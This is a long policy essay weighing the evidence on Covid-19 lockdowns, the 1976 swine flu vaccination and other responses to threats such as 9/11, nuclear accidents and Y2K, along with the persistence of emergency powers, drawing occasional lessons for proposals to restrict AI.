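Herby, Jonung and Hanke are economists who think lockdowns were a mistake. Fortune's *3 prominent economists slam covid lockdowns and school closures* (2022) reported the main finding of their first working paper, from early 2022, that lockdowns had reduced deaths by 0.2 percent. Fox News and the Daily Mail spread the figure widely, while Science Feedback, a fact-checking site, called the paper's methods questionable. The version published in 2024 gave a main estimate of 3.2 percent, or about 6,000 deaths prevented in Europe and 4,000 in the United States by the end of June 2020.

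In *Did lockdowns work?*, Herby, Jonung and Hanke found 19,646 studies and used 22 of them. Their estimate that lockdowns reduced deaths by 3.2 percent is a weighted average of eight studies based on the Oxford index. The eight results range from 35 percent fewer deaths to 12 percent more. The economists gave more weight to studies with smaller margins of error, so three of the eight carry about three-quarters of the weight. A simple average is 8.9 percent, and leaving out the one study in which lockdowns increased deaths would raise the weighted average to almost 5 percent. Their separate estimate from studies of particular measures was a 10.7 percent reduction, or 23,000 deaths avoided in Europe and 16,000 in the United States.

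A study can have a small margin of error and still be wrong. If governments imposed stricter rules where the epidemic was worse, lockdowns would look less useful than they were. Herby and colleagues reply that governments mostly copied their neighbours and acted before many people had died. They also excluded every study based on an epidemic model and every study that looked only at the timing of lockdowns. They admit that they forgot to include the timing rule in their published plan. They say they excluded the timing studies because they wanted to estimate the effect of an average lockdown, but an average can hide a large benefit from acting early.

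Their 3.2 percent estimate is also narrower than most readers assumed. It compares the average response with a policy of recommendations alone, and they count any compulsory measure as a lockdown, including a rule on masks. They accept that some compulsory measures may have been needed to make people take the danger seriously. The paper is therefore evidence that the strictest rules added less than their supporters claimed, but not that governments could safely have done nothing.

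Much of the gap between 6,000 and 3.1 million comes from this difference in baseline. Flaxman compared what happened with a world where people ignored the epidemic, while Herby and colleagues compared it with one where people were already frightened and governments were telling them what to do. The number of deaths prevented by orders alone could be far from both estimates.

The Royal Society, Britain's national academy of science, reached a more favourable conclusion in its 2023 review of the evidence, finding that such measures, including lockdowns, could produce "powerful, effective and prolonged reductions in viral transmission". The three economists replied in *U.K. Covid Lockdowns Royal Society Report Exaggerates Effectiveness* (Hanke, Herby and Jonung, 2023) that mandated restrictions had prevented only 6,000 to 32,000 deaths in Europe's first wave, compared with 72,000 flu deaths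 in a typical season. The flu figure is irrelevant, because the value of preventing 32,000 deaths doesn't depend on how many people die of something else. But the two sides were also measuring different outcomes, transmission and deaths. A measure that greatly slows transmission can save few lives if the same people catch the virus a month later, or many if the delay lasts until there is a vaccine. Counts that stop in June 2020 miss the lives saved by such a delay.

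### One week in March

The British argument is mostly about timing. On 16 March 2020 the government advised people to avoid unnecessary contact, and a week later it ordered them to stay at home. A witness statement to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023) estimates that the epidemic was doubling every 3.7 to 4.2 days in mid-March, fast enough for infections to more than triple in a week. The same witness complains that government advisers wanted several independent estimates before confirming a finding. Imperial College published its first estimate of how deadly the virus was on 11 February, but the advisers' joint statement gave one only after 1 March.

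In November 2025 the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's report on political decisions called the response "too little, too late". The Inquiry's *Module 2 Report ‘In Brief’ summary* finds that a lockdown one week earlier would have meant about 23,000 fewer deaths in England by 1 July 2020. Britain had recorded more than 235,000 deaths involving Covid-19 by the end of 2023, according to The Week's *UK’s COVID lockdown delay led to 23 000 excess deaths inquiry concludes* (2025).

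Knock and colleagues modelled the epidemic in England and put first-wave deaths at 48,600. They estimated that locking down a week earlier would have reduced deaths to 25,600 (range 15,900 to 38,400), saving between about 10,000 and 33,000 lives, and that locking down a week later would have raised deaths to 132,800. They warned that an earlier lockdown might have led to a larger second wave unless the government also brought its autumn measures forward.

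In February 2026, the Office for Statistics Regulation, which oversees official statistics, criticized the Inquiry in *Presentation of modelling in the Module 2 report* for writing that modelling had "established" the number. It also found that the model had shifted both the legal lockdown and the voluntary measures of 16 March to a week earlier. The Inquiry's secretary, Ben Connah, admitted in *Ben Connah to Ed Humpherson* that the wording was too definite but stood by the finding, which he said rested on all the evidence. Two Oxford academics, Carl Heneghan and Tom Jefferson, went further and called the figure a "what if" rather than a prediction. According to Johnston (2026), in *Covid inquiry under fire after claim 23,000 lives could have been saved*, they also complained that the modelling was not published in a peer-reviewed journal, but Knock and colleagues had published their modelling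 in one in 2021.

Wood and Wit (2021), in *Was R < 1 before the English lockdowns?*, rebuilt the model of Knock and colleagues to test the conclusion that only full lockdowns had brought R below 1. When they let R vary more flexibly over time, they found that infections were probably already falling before each of England's first two lockdowns. If they are right, the advice of 16 March and people's own fear, rather than the lockdown, ended the growth of the first wave. Giving that advice a week earlier could still have saved thousands of lives.

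The Inquiry's findings are closer to this view than its headlines suggest. It concluded that if the government had introduced restrictions sooner, the compulsory lockdown might have been shorter or unnecessary. But it rejected the claim that the government was wrong to lock down on 23 March, when it had clear advice that too many people would die otherwise. American evidence suggests a smaller benefit from locking down earlier. One study estimated that doing so a day earlier would have cut the death rate by 2.4 percent. Over a week, that compounds to about 16 percent, a third of the Inquiry's figure.

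### What the restrictions cost

The most visible cost was lost output. According to *COVID-19 and financial market response in China*, the economist Casey Mulligan estimated that American shutdowns reduced market production by 25 to 28 percent in the short run and put the loss at $7 trillion. American output was about $21 trillion a year, so at that rate it would take roughly a year of shutdown to lose that much. Wood and colleagues describe Britain's slump as the country's largest in 300 years.

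But a pandemic causes a recession even without government orders, because frightened customers stay at home. König and Winkler (2021), in *COVID-19*, studied growth in 42 countries and found that both deaths and strict rules reduced it. Which mattered more depended on the statistical method. Strict rules lowered growth in the same quarter, but growth partly recovered in the next. *Analysis of the Lockdown Effects on the Economy, Environment, and COVID-19 Spread* cites research suggesting that a lockdown right after an outbreak does only small and brief economic damage.

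Pupils lost about a third of a year's learning, and poorer children lost more, according to a review of 42 studies from 15 countries by Bastian Betthäuser and colleagues (2023). Patients also missed treatment. The waiting list for hospital care in England grew from about 4.6 million cases before the pandemic to a peak of about 7.7 million in 2023. Restrictions caused only part of this increase, since hospitals cancelled operations to make room for Covid-19 patients. But the Inquiry notes that the simple instruction to stay at home risked discouraging people who needed a doctor from seeing one.

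The loss of liberty is the hardest cost to measure, and governments gave it little formal weight. The Spectator Australia reports that, according to the Imperial College epidemiologist Neil Ferguson, the British government never asked its scientific advisers for measures that would minimize economic and social harm. He told the Inquiry that the advisers could have produced some.

A calculation for an invented country shows how much depends on the assumptions. The country has 60 million people, 50,000 of whom die in the first wave despite a 50-day lockdown, and output falls by $400 billion. In America, orders caused 7 of the 60 percentage points by which shopping trips fell. If they caused the same share of the invented country's fall in output, they cost it about $47 billion. If people would have paid an average of $20 a day to avoid confinement, their lost liberty adds $60 billion, bringing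 the total cost of the orders to about $107 billion.

The deaths prevented can be valued at $10 million each, the value of a statistical life. But most people who died of Covid-19 were old, and Wood and colleagues think it fairer to count years of life. Ten lost years at $100,000 each come to $1 million per death.

| Deaths without orders | Deaths prevented | Benefit at $10 million per death | Benefit at $1 million per death |
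|---|---|---|---|
| 51,700 (orders cut deaths by 3.2 percent) | 1,700 | $17 billion | $1.7 billion |
| 56,000 (orders cut deaths by 10.7 percent) | 6,000 | $60 billion | $6 billion |
| 100,000 (orders halved deaths) | 50,000 | $500 billion | $50 billion |
| 500,000 (close to Imperial's early forecasts for Britain) | 450,000 | $4.5 trillion | $450 billion |

If orders reduced deaths by 3.2 or 10.7 percent, they cost more than they were worth at either value placed on a life. If 500,000 people would have died without them, they were clearly worthwhile. The conclusion depends on which value is used only if orders halved deaths.

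The most negative and most positive assessments of lockdowns usually rely on inconsistent assumptions about deaths and costs. Critics often claim that lockdowns prevented very few deaths but blame them for the whole recession. If people would have stayed at home anyway, however, the orders did little economic damage as well as little good. Defenders make the opposite mistake when they credit lockdowns with saving hundreds of thousands of lives and blame the virus for the recession. The health and economic effects don't match perfectly, though, since an order that closes a garden centre may cost a lot and prevent hardly any infections.

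The calculation also leaves out school closures. If nine million pupils each lost $10,000 in future earnings, the closures would add $90 billion and nearly double the cost of the restrictions. This is a good reason to judge each measure separately, since the benefits of a short ban on large gatherings could easily exceed its harms in a country where those of closing schools for a year did not.

### New Zealand, Britain and Sweden

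New Zealand closed its border to most foreigners on 19 March 2020 and locked down a week later, before anyone there had died of the virus. By June it had no known cases, and for most of the next year people lived fairly normally while the border stayed closed. Britain locked down late. Sweden kept schools open for younger children and never ordered people to stay at home.

Researchers usually compare countries by excess deaths, meaning deaths beyond the number expected from earlier years. The World Health Organization estimates that in 2020 and 2021 Britain had about 110 excess deaths a year per 100,000 people and Sweden had about 60. New Zealand had fewer deaths than expected, partly because closing the border also kept out influenza.

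These figures favour early action, but they don't show that either Sweden's or New Zealand's policy would have worked in Britain. New Zealand is a remote group of islands that the virus reached late. Isolation had worked in similar places before. Khakurel, Sattenspiel and Mamelund (2025), in *Role of Nonpharmaceutical Interventions during 1918–1920 Influenza Pandemic, Alaska, USA*, found that 8 of 14 Alaskan localities with restrictions avoided the 1918 outbreak. Britain is an island too, but travellers had brought in the virus many times before the government reacted.

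Sweden did better than Britain but worse than Norway, Denmark and Finland in those two years, so whether its policy looks successful can depend on which country it is compared with. Imperial's model had projected about 35,000 first-wave deaths for a policy like Sweden's, but about 6,000 people died. This counts strongly against the model and suggests that Swedes changed their behaviour a good deal voluntarily. However, Sweden's rules were lighter than its neighbours' mainly at the start.

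The estimates also depend on how many deaths statisticians expected. Wood and colleagues calculate that Britain's ageing population would have added about 30,000 deaths a year even without the pandemic, so a method that ignores ageing makes the British record look worse than it was.

### Why people complied

In rich countries, fear seems to have kept more people at home than the law did. But governments created some of that fear, so the effects of the two are hard to separate. On 22 March 2020, behavioural scientists advising the British government wrote that "the perceived level of personal threat needs to be increased" among complacent people. The order to stay at home was also a warning. Herby and colleagues cite a survey that was under way when Boris Johnson announced the lockdown. People who answered after the announcement were more worried than those who had answered earlier that day,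 and more likely to say they had stopped going out at all.

Clear rules probably also helped. The Inquiry found that Britain's "Stay at Home" campaign was effective at maximizing compliance in the first lockdown. Later rules were complicated and differed between England, Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland. People confused advice with law, and the police sometimes found the rules practically impossible to enforce. Reports that ministers and their advisers had broken the rules damaged public confidence.

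Support nevertheless lasted longer than many people expected. In YouGov's polls, 93 percent of Britons backed the first lockdown in March 2020, and 85 percent of people in England backed another in January 2021. New Zealand's governing party won half the vote in October 2020, while the country's border was closed. Three years later the party got 27 percent, though by then voters were also angry about the cost of living. China kept the strictest rules of any large country until late 2022, then dropped most of them within weeks of street protests. Covid-19 suggests that popular support for severe restrictions can last about a year in a democracy if people can see the danger and expect the restrictions to end.

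This is limited encouragement for people who want to restrict AI. Most people stayed at home partly to protect themselves, and daily reports of deaths reminded them of the danger. A company deciding whether to train a more capable model gets no such reminder, and it may expect to profit if the danger turns out to be exaggerated. Compliance would therefore depend much more on legal enforcement, although regulators would have far fewer people to monitor.

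## How responses compared with the size of the threat

American governments closed schools and ordered people to stay at home in 2020. They did almost nothing of the kind in 1957, when a new influenza killed Americans at roughly three-fifths of Covid-19's first-year rate. The table compares danger and response for eight threats. "Too uncertain" means any figure would be a guess.

| Threat | Deaths that occurred | Deaths feared at the time | Main response | Cost of the response | Later judgement |
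|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Influenza, 1957 | 70,000 to 116,000 in the United States, perhaps a million worldwide | Fewer than in 1918, but no agreed figure | A vaccine | Too uncertain, but small | Vaccine too late, no agreement on whether closures would have helped |
| Swine flu, 1976 | 1 from the virus, about 20 from the vaccine | Up to 1 million in the United States | Vaccination of over 40 million Americans | $135 million, plus compensation | Right to make the vaccine, wrong to commit so early to using it |
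| Attacks of 11 September 2001 | Almost 3,000 | Too uncertain | Domestic security, and wars abroad | Over $1 trillion in ten years at home, and more for the wars | Excessive, unless it prevented very large attacks |
| Chernobyl, 1986 | About 30 within months, later cancer deaths too uncertain | Too uncertain | Relocation of about 335,000 people | Too uncertain | Most of the relocation unjustified |
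| Fukushima, 2011 | 1 officially blamed on radiation, over 2,000 linked to the evacuation and its aftermath | Too uncertain | Evacuation of about 160,000 people, and Germany's faster nuclear phase-out | Roughly $200 billion in Japan, including damage, and €3–8 billion a year in Germany | Long absence unjustified, first evacuation easier to defend |
| Year-2000 computer fault | None known | Too uncertain | Repair of software | Very roughly $300–600 billion worldwide | Divided |
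| Covid-19 | About 7 million recorded, probably over 15 million | 2.2 million in the United States if nobody reacted | Restrictions, then vaccines | Trillions of dollars, but the restrictions' share is too uncertain | Divided, with most criticism of long school closures |
| Nuclear war | None since 1945 | Hundreds of millions | Deterrence and arms control | Too uncertain | Too uncertain |

The column of feared deaths has the most gaps because officials seldom record an estimate. The Soviet government hid the danger at Chernobyl from its citizens, and estimates of the eventual cancer deaths range from about 4,000 to tens of thousands. The cost of the response to the threat of nuclear war is also uncertain. The United States spent about $5.5 trillion on nuclear weapons up to 1996, but those weapons were a large part of the danger as well as the response to it.

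What officials believed when they decided is a better test of these responses than cost per death, since a good response reduces deaths and so raises that figure. The swine flu scare of 1976 has the fullest record of those beliefs. Officials then were partly trying to avoid a repeat of what happened in the 1957 flu pandemic.

### A late vaccine in 1957

The virologist Maurice Hilleman spotted the new influenza strain before it reached the United States and predicted that it would arrive in the first week of September, as schools reopened. According to Smithsonian Magazine, the US Public Health Service ignored him. "I was declared crazy," he said later. He sent samples to the six biggest drug companies anyway, and they made a vaccine.

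*Public Health and Medical Responses to the 1957-58 Influenza Pandemic* (Henderson, Courtney and colleagues, 2009) reports that about a quarter of Americans caught the virus. Health officials soon decided that they could not stop or slow it. They quarantined nobody, did not restrict travel and deliberately let conferences, church services and sports events go ahead. They concentrated on treating the sick and keeping essential services running. Henderson and colleagues think the vaccine had no appreciable effect on the pandemic, because too little was ready in time and it was only moderately effective.

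The late vaccine was a clear failure, since the government might have had more doses sooner if it had listened to Hilleman. The case for also closing schools or banning gatherings is less clear. Most patients recovered within days, and nobody had good evidence that closures would do more than delay infections. Still, a measure that prevented a tenth of the deaths would have saved between 7,000 and 11,600 Americans, and officials don't seem to have weighed that against the drawbacks.

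The vaccine was so scarce that a black market developed. Another pandemic in 1968 also arrived before most of the vaccine was available. From 1971, federal health officials held workshops on how to do better.

### The swine flu decision of 1976

In January 1976, recruits at Fort Dix, an Army training camp in New Jersey, fell ill. One refused to go to hospital, went on an overnight hike and died. The federal Center for Disease Control (CDC) found swine influenza in samples from him and three others. *The Swine Flu Affair* (Neustadt and Fineberg, 1978), written at the request of the next administration's health secretary, uses official files and interviews to reconstruct what happened next.

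The Army eventually counted one death and thirteen sick men, and blood tests suggested that up to 500 recruits had caught the virus. But investigators found no spread between people anywhere else, including the surrounding towns, other camps and abroad. An ordinary strain soon dominated at Fort Dix.

Neustadt and Fineberg give several reasons why such a small outbreak caused so much alarm. The virus had passed from person to person, which swine influenza had rarely been known to do since the 1920s. Americans under 50 probably had no immunity. Its surface proteins differed from those of the strains then circulating, and leading specialists assumed that a pandemic always followed such a change. Most alarmingly, specialists believed that a virus of this type had caused the 1918 pandemic, which killed about 500,000 Americans, many of them young adults.

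There were also reasons for calm. Antibiotics could now treat the bacterial pneumonia that had killed many of the 1918 victims, and the swine viruses of the 1920s had been mild. No laboratory test could show how deadly the new virus was.

The CDC's advisory committee met on 10 March. Most members privately put the chance of a pandemic between 2 and 20 percent, and the virologist Edwin Kilbourne thought one very likely. Nobody said a number aloud, because they regarded their figures as personal judgement and not science. Russell Alexander, a public health professor, asked what evidence would make them store the vaccine instead of using it, but got no answer. The CDC's staff had already rejected storage because air travellers could spread influenza across the country in days, while a vaccine took two weeks to give immunity.

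Officials then made the danger sound greater each time they described it. David Sencer, the CDC's director, wrote a memorandum describing a "strong possibility" of widespread swine influenza and proposing to immunize 213 million people in three months. On 15 March David Mathews, the Secretary of Health, Education and Welfare, asked how probable a pandemic was, and an official told him, "Unknown." That day Mathews wrote to the budget director that the virus would kill a million Americans in 1976. Experts had privately put the odds of a pandemic at 2 to 20 percent, and few of them expected the disease to be severe. Within five days, Mathews was describing a pandemic as certain and twice as deadly as the one in 1918.

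President Gerald Ford met a group of scientists on 24 March and asked for a show of hands, and every hand went up. He offered to hear doubts in private and waited in his office for a few minutes. He then announced that he would ask Congress for $135 million to vaccinate every American. One of the scientists later regretted not telling him to wait until the threat was real.

### Judging the decision in March and in December

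The spending was fairly easy to justify given what officials knew in March 1976. Schoenbaum, McNeil and Kavet (1976) collected anonymous estimates from experts and calculated that an epidemic could cost the country more than $6 billion if nobody tried to prevent it. If vaccination would have avoided half of that loss, a $135 million programme would break even at a 4.5 percent chance of an epidemic, near the bottom of the committee's private range.

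Schoenbaum and colleagues' own analysis was less favourable to Ford's plan. They assumed a 10 percent chance of an epidemic and found that offering the vaccine to everybody would not give the best return. A programme for adults of 25 and over would pay for itself if more than 59 percent accepted the vaccine. In an August Gallup poll, 53 percent of Americans said they intended to have it. The analysis appeared on 30 September, the day before vaccination began, which was too late to inform Ford's decision.

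Counting lives strengthens the case for acting. Suppose a pandemic would have killed 50,000 Americans and the full programme would have saved half of them. If the chance of a pandemic was 10 percent, the programme would have prevented 2,500 expected deaths, at $54,000 each. If the chance was 2 percent, it would have prevented 500, at $270,000 each, or about $1.5 million in today's money.

Ford had to decide whether to order the vaccine and whether to give it to people, but Sencer's memorandum combined the two decisions. The order was urgent because manufacturers grow the vaccine in eggs and had to secure a supply of them. The decision to start injections didn't have to be made in March. Storing the vaccine would have saved little money, since about $100 million of the budget was for buying it, but it would have spared people the side effects if no pandemic came.

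Waiting would also have led to more deaths if a pandemic did come. If the delay lost a fifth of the 25,000 lives that the programme could save, 5,000 more people would have died. The vaccine turned out to kill about one person in 2 million, or 100 people if 200 million were vaccinated. With these numbers, vaccinating at once saves more lives than waiting if the chance of a pandemic is above 2 percent. Officials in March didn't know about the side effect, but even if they had, most of the committee's private estimates would have supported vaccinating.

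By the summer of 1976 nobody had found another case of swine flu, and most specialists thought the odds of a pandemic were falling every week. In July Ford asked Theodore Cooper, the senior health official under Mathews, whether anything had changed. Cooper replied that a pandemic was still possible and its probability still unknown. Neustadt and Fineberg point out that a probability cannot fall if it starts as "unknown". Had Cooper told Ford 10 percent in March, he could have told him 1 percent in July, and Ford would have had a reason to stop the vaccination programme. Anyone who wants to restrict AI but refuses to put even a rough number on the danger will have the same problem, because no amount of reassuring evidence would then count towards lifting the restriction.

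The swine flu vaccination programme nearly stopped because insurers refused to cover the manufacturers. Congress was reluctant to help until a mysterious pneumonia broke out among people who had attended an American Legion convention in Philadelphia. For four days in August, the outbreak looked as if it might be swine flu. It wasn't, but Congress soon passed a law making the government liable for claims against the vaccine.

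Vaccination began on 1 October. Ten days later three people over 70 died in Pittsburgh shortly after their injections, and nine states suspended the programme. A CDC official explained that among people aged 70 to 74, about 10 to 12 in every 100,000 die each day. Some people that age were bound to die soon after a harmless injection. Neustadt and Fineberg think the CDC should have told reporters this beforehand.

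In November a doctor in Minnesota reported a vaccinated patient with Guillain-Barré syndrome, a paralysis that usually passes but can kill. More cases followed, and Cooper suspended the programme on 16 December. The CDC's data suggested that vaccination made the syndrome eleven times as likely, though the risk was still only about 1 in 105,000. That implies about 380 cases and 20 deaths among the 40 million people vaccinated. The expected pandemic never came, so vaccination brought no benefit to offset this harm.

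The public remembers the 1976 swine flu vaccination programme as a fiasco. Neustadt and Fineberg judge it less harshly, because it reached twice as many people as any earlier influenza campaign and its surveillance system was good enough to detect a very rare side effect. They would have had manufacturers make the vaccine in the spring, but started mass vaccination only after a second outbreak of an agreed size. That plan looks better than Ford's even without hindsight, because he could have adopted it in March on the same evidence. More people might have died under it if the virus had returned suddenly, but leading sceptics in the states told Neustadt and Fineberg that they could have planned and vaccinated within two months.

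### Terrorism and nuclear accidents

The political scientist John Mueller and the engineer Mark Stewart have made the best-known case that the United States overreacted to the attacks of 11 September 2001. In *Balancing the Risks, Benefits, and Costs of Homeland Security* (2011), they estimate that the increase in domestic security spending totalled more than $1 trillion over ten years. In another paper, they estimate that the increase had reached $75 billion a year by 2010, including $15 billion for intelligence.

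They ask how many attacks the extra $75 billion a year would have to prevent to be worth the money, assuming it removes 45 percent of the risk. If a typical attack would do $100 million of damage, the spending breaks even only if the country would otherwise suffer 1,667 such attacks a year, or more than four a day. Counting only lives, it would have to save 5,000 people a year, even at $15 million each, the highest value that a Cato Institute analyst considered.

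The total also leaves out some harms. Mueller and Stewart mention 2,300 extra deaths on American roads by the end of 2003, because people who were afraid of flying or tired of airport queues drove instead. That is more than three-quarters of the number killed in the attacks.

The main objection is that a few enormous attacks could matter more than thousands of small ones. If an attack on the scale of September 2001 costs $200 billion, the spending breaks even only if it prevents five such attacks every six years, which still seems far more than would occur. But if a nuclear explosion in a city would cost $5 trillion, preventing one about every thirty years would be enough to justify the spending. Mueller and Stewart think terrorists are very unlikely to get a nuclear weapon. Their case against the spending is convincing for airport queues and local police equipment, but much less certain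 for guarding uranium.

Philip Thomas, a professor of risk management at Bristol, led a study of relocation after nuclear accidents. His team used the J-value, which is the cost of a safety measure divided by the most it would be reasonable to pay for the life expectancy it gains. A measure with a J-value above 1 costs too much. In *J-value assessment of relocation measures following the nuclear power plant accidents* (2017), Waddington, Thomas and colleagues judged relocation unjustified for 75 percent of the 335,000 people who had to move after Chernobyl, and for all 160,000 who left their homes after Fukushima.

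The Soviet authorities relocated 116,000 people in the months after the Chernobyl accident and another 220,000 four years later, according to South West Nuclear Hub's *J-Value Rating Service For Assessing Nuclear Safety Systems*. By then much of the radiation had decayed, and the second move saved people three months of life at most. The University of Bristol's *Homes should not be abandoned after a big nuclear accident* concludes that few people, if any, should have to leave after such accidents.

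This claim goes too far if it covers the first days after the accident. The study relies on radiation doses that scientists worked out afterwards, but in March 2011 nobody knew whether the damaged reactors at Fukushima would release much more. The head of Japan's Atomic Energy Commission drew up a worst case in which people might have had to leave areas up to 250 kilometres away, including Tokyo. The J-value also measures only money and length of life, so it doesn't account for people who would have found living on contaminated land intolerable. But relocation was harmful too, as the deaths linked to the Fukushima evacuation show, so the study is still strong evidence against keeping people away for years.

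Fukushima also changed policy in countries that had no accident. Germany shut almost half of its reactors within months and decided to close the rest by 2022. In *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out*, Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2022) put the cost to society at €3 billion to €8 billion a year. They trained a computer model on hourly power plant records to estimate how Germany would have generated its electricity with the reactors still running. They found that coal plants and imports had mostly replaced the lost nuclear power, and that more than half of the cost came from deaths from air pollution.

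The estimate depends on its assumptions, especially the value placed on each death, which determines most of the total. In an earlier version, Jarvis and colleagues put the cost at about $12 billion a year, and Marginal Revolution's *Nuclear Energy Saves Lives* (2020) quotes their figure of 1,100 extra deaths a year. Supporters of the phase-out argue that it encouraged investment in wind and solar power, an effect that a comparison of existing plants cannot fully measure.

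Even at the low estimate, the phase-out's cost is hard to justify by the risk of an accident. Avoiding a severe accident in Germany that would cost €400 billion is worth €3 billion a year only if the accident's annual probability is at least 0.75 percent. The world had seen two accidents on the scale of Chernobyl and Fukushima in about 15,000 reactor-years. At that rate, the ten German reactors that closed by the end of 2017 would have had one about every 750 years, an annual probability of 0.13 percent. Jarvis and colleagues suggest that policymakers and the public underestimated the harm from coal smoke, which kills people even when plants run normally.

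### The money nobody spent before 2020

Governments made the opposite mistake with pandemics. In 2016 an international commission organized by the US National Academy of Medicine estimated that pandemics would cost an average of $60 billion a year. It recommended spending an additional $4.5 billion a year on preventing and preparing for them, mostly on research and on public health systems in poorer countries. That spending would have paid for itself if it reduced the expected loss by 7.5 percent. The United States alone had added $75 billion to its annual spending on domestic security, about 17 times as much.

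Governments provided only part of the money. The main US federal grant for preparing state and local health departments for emergencies had shrunk by more than a quarter since the early 2000s. The International Monetary Fund later projected that Covid-19 would cost the world economy nearly $14 trillion by the end of 2024, enough to fund the commission's programme for about 3,000 years.

This comparison may overstate the neglect, because the programme might not have stopped Covid-19. In October 2019 a group of research institutes ranked the United States first and Britain second among 195 countries for epidemic preparedness, and both then suffered badly. Laboratories and plans are of limited use if a government is slow to act. But the commission's case didn't depend on preventing any particular pandemic. At about 60 cents per person per year, preparation needed only a small chance of success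 to be worthwhile.

### Why danger and response diverge

The psychologist Paul Slovic's research on what makes a risk frightening explains much of this pattern. In studies he summarized in 1987, he and his colleagues asked people to rate dozens of hazards and found that perceived risk depended mostly on dread and unfamiliarity. Dread was highest for hazards that people could not control and that might kill many at once. Unfamiliarity was highest for new hazards with invisible or delayed effects. The number of deaths in an ordinary year mattered much less. College students and members of the League of Women Voters ranked nuclear power as the riskiest of thirty activities and technologies, while a group of experts ranked it twentieth.

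People especially dread nuclear accidents and terrorism, while influenza and coal smoke are familiar. Slovic didn't think the public was simply wrong, because people may reasonably care about two things that a count of deaths doesn't measure: whether anyone agreed to a risk and whether it could destroy a whole community.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues that strong emotion makes people concentrate on the worst outcome and neglect its probability. In one experiment he cites, Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee asked people what they would pay to avoid a risk of losing $20 or of receiving a painful electric shock. To avoid losing the $20, the typical answer was $1 when the chance was 1 percent and $18 when it was 99 percent. To avoid the shock, it was $7 at 1 percent and only $10 at 99 percent. Mueller and Stewart accuse American security officials of neglecting probability in the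 same way. Sunstein wants governments to inform frightened people rather than simply obey them, though he accepts that fear is itself a harm worth reducing.

Neither theory easily explains why the same disease produced so little action in 1957 and so much in 1976. Part of the answer is memory of the 1918 pandemic, which *The Swine Flu Episode and the Fog of Epidemics* (2006) describes as a strong influence on the 1976 decision. Cooper's father, a doctor, had told him terrible stories about 1918, and Mathews sent colleagues a new book about the pandemic.

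Officials also had their careers and reputations to think about. Mathews told Neustadt and Fineberg that "unknown" had to mean a probability above zero, and that this was enough to require action, because no politician could tell voters after a pandemic that the chance had seemed too small to act on. He was expecting voters to neglect probability more than he was neglecting it himself. Officials have less incentive to act on dangers that few voters are thinking about, because nobody gets much credit for preventing them.

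### The year-2000 fault

The year-2000 computer fault is the standard example of the preparedness paradox, in which successful prevention looks unnecessary. Programmers had stored years as two digits to save memory, so many computers would read 2000 as 1900. Some people feared power cuts, failed banks and even accidental missile launches. Companies and governments spent years repairing their software, at a cost of about $100 billion in the United States alone. When very little went wrong on 1 January 2000, many people concluded that the threat had been a hoax.

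The Year 2000 computer bug did cause harm. It made a hospital computer in Sheffield miscalculate the ages of pregnant women and give 154 of them wrong estimates of their risk of having a baby with Down's syndrome. A faulty repair for the bug also left American intelligence unable to use information from some spy satellites for a few days.

Places that did much less to prepare for Y2K also had few problems, which is a better argument for sceptics than the quiet New Year. Italy and Russia started late and spent little, and many small American businesses did nothing. Defenders of the repairs answer that these countries relied less on computers and used software that companies elsewhere had already repaired. Both sides are probably partly right. Repairing the computers that ran banks and power grids was very valuable, but small shop owners could have waited to see what broke.

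The Y2K bug is easier to judge than most cases because engineers could set a computer's clock forward to 2000 and watch an unrepaired program fail. Such tests showed that the danger was real before anyone removed it, but they could not show that every repair was worth the money.

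## Whether emergency powers ended with the emergency

The American government stopped vaccinating people against swine flu eleven weeks after it started. Critics of restriction, however, expect most emergency measures to last much longer than they should. The Cato Institute's *No, Senator Sanders, There’s Not an AI National Emergency* quoted the novelist Robert Heinlein's line "There is nothing as permanent as a temporary emergency" after Senator Bernie Sanders called AI a "national emergency" in December 2026.

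Covid-19 is the largest test of the claim that emergency measures outlast the emergency. Governments eventually lifted nearly all the restrictions on daily life, but many kept the legal power to impose them again. Critics who make the claim are therefore mostly wrong about the restrictions but have a much better case about the powers.

### What 144 governments did

*Pandemic backsliding* (Edgell, Lachapelle and colleagues, 2021) describes how the V-Dem Institute at the University of Gothenburg in Sweden tracked emergency measures in 144 countries from March 2020 to June 2021. Research assistants answered 15 questions about each country, covering seven kinds of abuse: discrimination, breaches of rights that governments may not suspend even in an emergency, violent enforcement, measures without a time limit, limits on the legislature, official disinformation and restrictions on the media. Lockdowns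 and postponed elections did not count as abuses in themselves.

In 2020, 51 countries imposed emergency measures with no end date, and 43 still had such measures in December. Without an end date, these governments could keep their powers too long. But the figures don't show that any had done so, because the pandemic was still spreading fast that month.

Abuses became less common over time. Kolvani, Lundstedt and colleagues (2021) report in *Pandemic Backsliding* that 96 of the 144 countries had moderate or major violations in the spring of 2020 and 61 did a year later. The number with none doubled from 17 to 34. Election delays also became less common. According to *Democratic health in the corona pandemic*, governments postponed 80 elections between February 2020 and February 2022, most of them in the first few months, and held about twice as many on time.

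The most common abuse was restricting the media, which 98 countries did severely at some point. This figure probably overstates the pandemic's effect, because V-Dem's researchers could not always separate new restrictions from existing censorship. The scores on most other questions are biased toward understating abuses. Edgell, Lachapelle and colleagues write on the project's website, *Pandemic Backsliding*, that they told coders to choose the milder score when in doubt.

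Courts stopped some abuses. Lesotho's High Court ruled that the prime minister had shut parliament illegally, and parliament met again. In El Salvador, however, President Nayib Bukele defied three rulings against arbitrary arrests, and in May 2021 he engineered a purge of the judges who had issued them. *COVID-19 and democracy*, a review of published research, cites studies that found executive power growing in countries where democracy was already weakening, including El Salvador, Hungary and India. Hungary is the clearest case of a government keeping emergency powers after the original reason for them had passed. In 2022 it replaced the pandemic emergency with a new one that cited the war in Ukraine.

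V-Dem stopped coding in June 2021, so its data can't show how many governments kept their powers after the pandemic. The World Health Organization declared the global emergency over in May 2023, and by then hardly any countries still ordered people to stay at home.

### American limits on governors

In Michigan, restrictions outlasted the emergency power that created them. Governor Gretchen Whitmer declared an emergency in March 2020 and issued nearly 200 orders. On 2 October the state's Supreme Court ruled that she could not continue the emergency without the legislature's approval. Within days, the state health department issued new rules on masks and gatherings under a different law. The Mackinac Center's *Trump, Whitmer and the problem of emergency powers* (2026) counts 30 Michigan laws that give officials emergency powers. In 2022 the legislature passed eight bills to limit these powers,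 but Whitmer vetoed them all.

The Mackinac Center's lawyers helped to bring the case, so it is not neutral, but it is right that the ruling left officials with plenty of power. The Center doesn't mention that officials stopped using these powers when the health department lifted its main restrictions in June 2021, although the powers remained in place.

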